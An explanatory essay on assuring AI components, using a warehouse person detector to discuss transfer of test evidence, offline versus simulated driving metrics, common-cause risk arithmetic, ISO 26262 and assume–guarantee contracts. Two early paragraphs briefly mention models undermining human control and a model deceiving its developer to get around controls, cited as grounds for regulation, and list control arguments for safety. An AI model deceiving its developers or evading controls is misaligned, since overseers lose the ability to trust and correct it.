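Evidence can carry over too. The company staged 2,000 encounters to test the person detector, and both customers can use the results because they run the same file with the same camera. The results stop applying once a customer changes the model. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular task, alters its weights and makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete. If the warehouse fine-tunes the detector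 on its own images, the company's test report covers a different network from the one the warehouse runs.

The argument for model-level properties is strongest for abilities and dispositions that would be dangerous in nearly any setting, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon or a tendency to undermine human control. Lawmakers have partly accepted this argument. As Singhal notes, the EU AI Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Under California's frontier AI law, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

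McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this kind of work upstream safety and the traditional analysis of a particular use downstream safety. They review four types of argument that researchers have proposed for advanced AI:

| Argument | Claim | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting | The model |
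| Control | Measures around the model prevent such outcomes | The system |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause them but behaves as intended | The model |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model not to be a catastrophic risk | The adviser |

Inability is the property that comes closest to supporting a safety claim without an application. If a model can't do something in any setting, the claim that it won't do it doesn't depend on where it is used. The person detector can't design a virus, no matter who installs it, because it can only output "person" or "nobody".

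Inability is much harder to show for a general-purpose model, because its abilities depend on the software and instructions around it. Raza and colleagues note that the same model can even get different scores depending on whether evaluators use its internal probabilities or the text it writes. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of problems with a standard setup and all of them with a setup adapted to it. Each score describes the model together with its setup, and testers who used only the standard setup would underestimate its ability by 30 percentage points.

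Such an error is dangerous for a claim of inability, because users may later build a better setup than the testers did. McDermid and colleagues also doubt how strong this type of argument can be when nobody fully understands the model. They are even more sceptical of deference, because an adviser trained on the same data may share the model's blind spots.

### Scores on recordings and results on the road

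The dispute would matter less if general scores predicted what happens in use. Driving researchers can check whether they do by scoring a driving program offline, against recorded human or expert driving, and then letting it control a simulated car. The program's mistakes do not change what the camera sees next in a recording, but in the simulator a small steering error puts the car in a slightly different place, where the next error may be larger.

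Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer from camera images and tested them at several points during training. The offline score was steering error, measured as the average squared difference from an expert's steering. Each network also attempted 25 trips in a simulated town and weather it had not trained on. Among the half with the best offline scores, the correlation between steering error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so steering error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success.

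Two of the networks had similar average steering errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. The network that crashed sometimes made a large mistake in a turn, which hardly affected its average error over hours of driving.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included images from side cameras. These cameras show roughly what a car would see after straying from the expert's path, so the test was more like actual driving. The same offline score could also predict one driving result better than another, because the distance a car covered towards its goal had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance it drove between infractions.

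Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, used longer routes and more types of driving outcome than earlier studies, and found even weaker correlations between offline error and driving performance. They attribute this to recordings in which almost nothing dangerous happens and to error measures that ignore consequences. For example, a program that merges left when the human merged right gets the same error whether the left lane is empty or occupied. Giving more weight to moments when the network was uncertain improved the correlation by over 13% in simulation, and by more on a small remote-controlled car.

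These studies tested steering or planned paths, whereas the person detector only detects people. Aich and colleagues cite work by Schreier and others in which a standard score for object detection correlated better with simulated driving. In 2020, Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change a driving program's plan. Missing a pedestrian ahead can then count as a larger error than missing a parked car behind. This score is more relevant to safety because it takes into account part of the application, the program that acts on the detections.

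Newer offline scores include estimates of collisions and progress. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight driving programs on an offline benchmark, NAVSIM, and a simulated driving test, Bench2Drive. They compared the order in which each ranks the programs:

| Study | Offline measure | Correlation with driving result |
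|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, with side cameras | 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues | Combined NAVSIM score | 0.90 |
| Wang and colleagues | Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Wang and colleagues | Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |

A correlation of 0.90 is high, but it comes from only eight programs. With that few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, so the 0.45 for collisions is inconclusive. Wang and colleagues tested the older measure, the distance between the planned and the recorded path, on seven programs and found no significant correlation with driving performance.

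The offline collision measure could still predict collisions despite its weak result, because the driving result combines progress with penalties for many kinds of fault. Under one scoring protocol, a car's score is multiplied by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and by 0.7 each time it drives too slowly. Driving too slowly twice therefore lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

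A program called SafeDrive had the best offline scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but came fifth in the driving test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving slowly, but they also say that the protocol used for these results reports slow driving separately. Whatever the reason for its ranking, a warehouse manager might well prefer SafeDrive.

*iPad* (2025), a paper on a driving model of that name, reports that across 20 saved versions of the model, those with better offline collision scores tended to do worse in simulated driving. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the recorded traffic used for offline scoring can't react to the car.

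General scores seem to work better for comparing closely related models. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research that found that, within a single family of models, offline error and failures in simulated driving follow a regular curve as data and computing power grow. The relationship did not hold between families. Even within a family, researchers must first measure driving failures to find the curve, and a curve for one kind of road does not predict the number of injuries in a warehouse.

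### The same 25 misses in a risk calculation

To estimate that number, an engineer has to combine the miss rate with facts about the place. Suppose people approach the vehicle in a busy warehouse 1,000 times a year, half of them in dim light. The detector misses 2.5% of them, which leaves 25 undetected approaches. The vehicle also has a backup, a laser scanner that stops it when something is close ahead. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that somebody gets hurt whenever both fail. The expected number of harmful events a year is then

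*H* = *N* × P(*D*) × P(*B* ∣ *D*)

where *N* is the number of approaches, P(*D*) is the detector's miss rate, and P(*B* ∣ *D*) is the probability that the backup fails given that the detector has missed someone.

If the backup fails once in 1,000 approaches, independently of the detector, *H* = 1,000 × 0.025 × 0.001 = 0.025, or one harmful event in 40 years. But dust may blind both the camera and the scanner. If the backup fails in one in 10 of the cases that the detector misses, *H* = 2.5, or 2.5 harmful events a year.

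| Place and backup | Undetected approaches | Backup also fails | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, independent scanner | 25 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.025 |
| Warehouse, dust blinds both | 25 | 1 in 10 | 2.5 |
| Warehouse, second copy of the network on the same images | 25 | Every time | 25 |
| Shop, no backup | 25 | Does not apply | 0 |

The detector's miss rate is the same in all four rows, and the backup scanner's failure rate would not show the dust problem very clearly either. If the scanner still fails only once in 1,000 approaches when the detector works, its overall failure rate in the dusty warehouse is 0.025 × 0.1 + 0.975 × 0.001, or about 0.35%. That is 3.5 times as high as before, while there are 100 times as many harmful events.

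Even when the failure rates of both parts are known exactly, *H* can vary widely. If the detector misses 2.5% of approaches and the scanner fails in 0.1% of them, *H* can be anything from 0 to 1, because the two may never fail together or the detector may miss every approach in which the scanner fails.

In such a case, safety engineers call the dust a common cause. McDermid and colleagues expect the same difficulty with AI components, because two apparently different models trained on the same data probably have similar limitations. A company that replaced the scanner with another supplier's network might gain much less than it would expect from the two test reports.

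The general property still matters in the warehouse. If retraining halves the miss rate and P(*B* ∣ *D*) stays the same, the number of harmful events halves too.

### Components for a vehicle nobody has designed yet

Car makers faced a similar problem before AI. A supplier of computer chips or motors often develops a part before knowing which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, allows such a part to be developed as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and conditions of use, develops and tests the part against them, and hands them over with it. The integrator, who builds the part into a car, has to check that the assumptions hold there. If an assumption doesn't hold, somebody has to change the car or the part, or show that the difference is harmless.

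The name is slightly misleading, because the part has an assumed context. The supplier replaces the unknown application with a description of the applications it is prepared to support.

McDermid and colleagues conclude that, in practice, analysing a component in all its possible arrangements is harder than analysing one actual car. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have a motor for each wheel, one at the back and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back, and the supplier had to analyse every arrangement because the effects of a failure differ. If a motor that drives one wheel suddenly stops, the car may pull to one side, whereas the failure of a single motor on the rear axle mainly slows the car down.

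According to McDermid and colleagues, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before maintenance. A supplier who assumed the robot would be used only in factories might leave out the force limits that a care home needs, and no test against the factory requirements would reveal the omission.

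They also compare the general tests that AI companies run on their models to the analysis of an element out of context. But a language model has more uses than anyone can list, whereas a motor has only a handful of possible arrangements. Analysis out of context is more practical for the person detector, because its supplier can describe a few dozen conditions and refuse to support any others.

### A contract for the person detector

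Computer scientists have a more exact form of the same idea, the assume–guarantee contract. It consists of assumptions *A* about a component's surroundings and guarantees *G* about what the component does. The component fulfils the contract if *G* is true whenever *A* is true:

*A* ⇒ *G*

If *A* is false, the contract guarantees nothing. The integrator also has to prove that the actual surroundings *E* satisfy the assumptions (*E* ⇒ *A*), and that all the components' guarantees together imply the safety requirement *S*. For a detector with guarantee *G* and a backup with guarantee *G*′, the second statement is (*G* and *G*′) ⇒ *S*.

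For the person detector, a contract might look like this:

| Assumption | How the warehouse can check it |
|---|---|
| Light between 20 and 1,000 lux | A sensor stops the vehicle outside this range |
| Person 1 to 12 metres away, at least half visible | Keep shelves and pallets back from the aisle |
| Named camera, clean lens, clear air | Daily cleaning and a dust sensor |
| Same model file and decision threshold as in the test | Compare the installed file and settings with the test record |
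| Clothing, postures and floors like those in the test | Compare a month of recordings with the test images |

If all of these hold, the company guarantees that the detector misses at most 1.7% of people in good light and 5.2% in dim light, and that it responds within a tenth of a second. The guaranteed miss rates are the 95% upper confidence limits from the staged test, so they are higher than the measured rates of 1% and 4%.

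The contract mentions neither a vehicle nor an injury, so the company can offer it to both customers. The shop needs only the limits on the miss rate to work out how far off its count may be. For the warehouse, the limits imply at most 500 × 0.017 + 500 × 0.052 = 34.5 undetected approaches a year. An engineer relying on the guarantee has to use this figure instead of the best estimate of 25.

One component's guarantee can also satisfy another's assumption. If the lighting supplier guarantees at least 20 lux whenever the mains power is on, the warehouse no longer has to prove separately that the aisle is bright enough, but it has to deal with power cuts.

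Dust can defeat this arrangement. It makes the detector's assumption of clear air false, and the scanner's contract probably contains the same assumption. Both guarantees then lapse, and the vehicle may hit somebody even though each component meets its contract. The warehouse needs a dust sensor that stops the vehicle, and the risk calculation should include that sensor's failure rate.

Suppose the air is clear and the scanner's supplier guarantees at most one failure in 1,000 approaches. Without evidence about how often the detector and the scanner fail together, the two contracts prove only a limit of one harmful event a year, which the scanner's contract would prove alone. To justify a figure near 0.025, the warehouse has to test the two components together in its own aisles, because neither supplier can measure joint failures with a component it has never seen.

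The last assumption in the table is the hardest to check because it covers every condition nobody thought to list. Ullrich and colleagues suggest using out-of-distribution detection to monitor such hidden assumptions during operation, so that the operator can restrict use or change the method when one fails.

McDermid and colleagues want suppliers to pass on what they know about how a model tends to fail, so that integrators can ask what each weakness would mean where the model will be used. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ, whether the same sign has the same meaning, and whether the car can still recognize it from the same distance. The company that sells the person detector could similarly warn its customers about reflections from polished floors.
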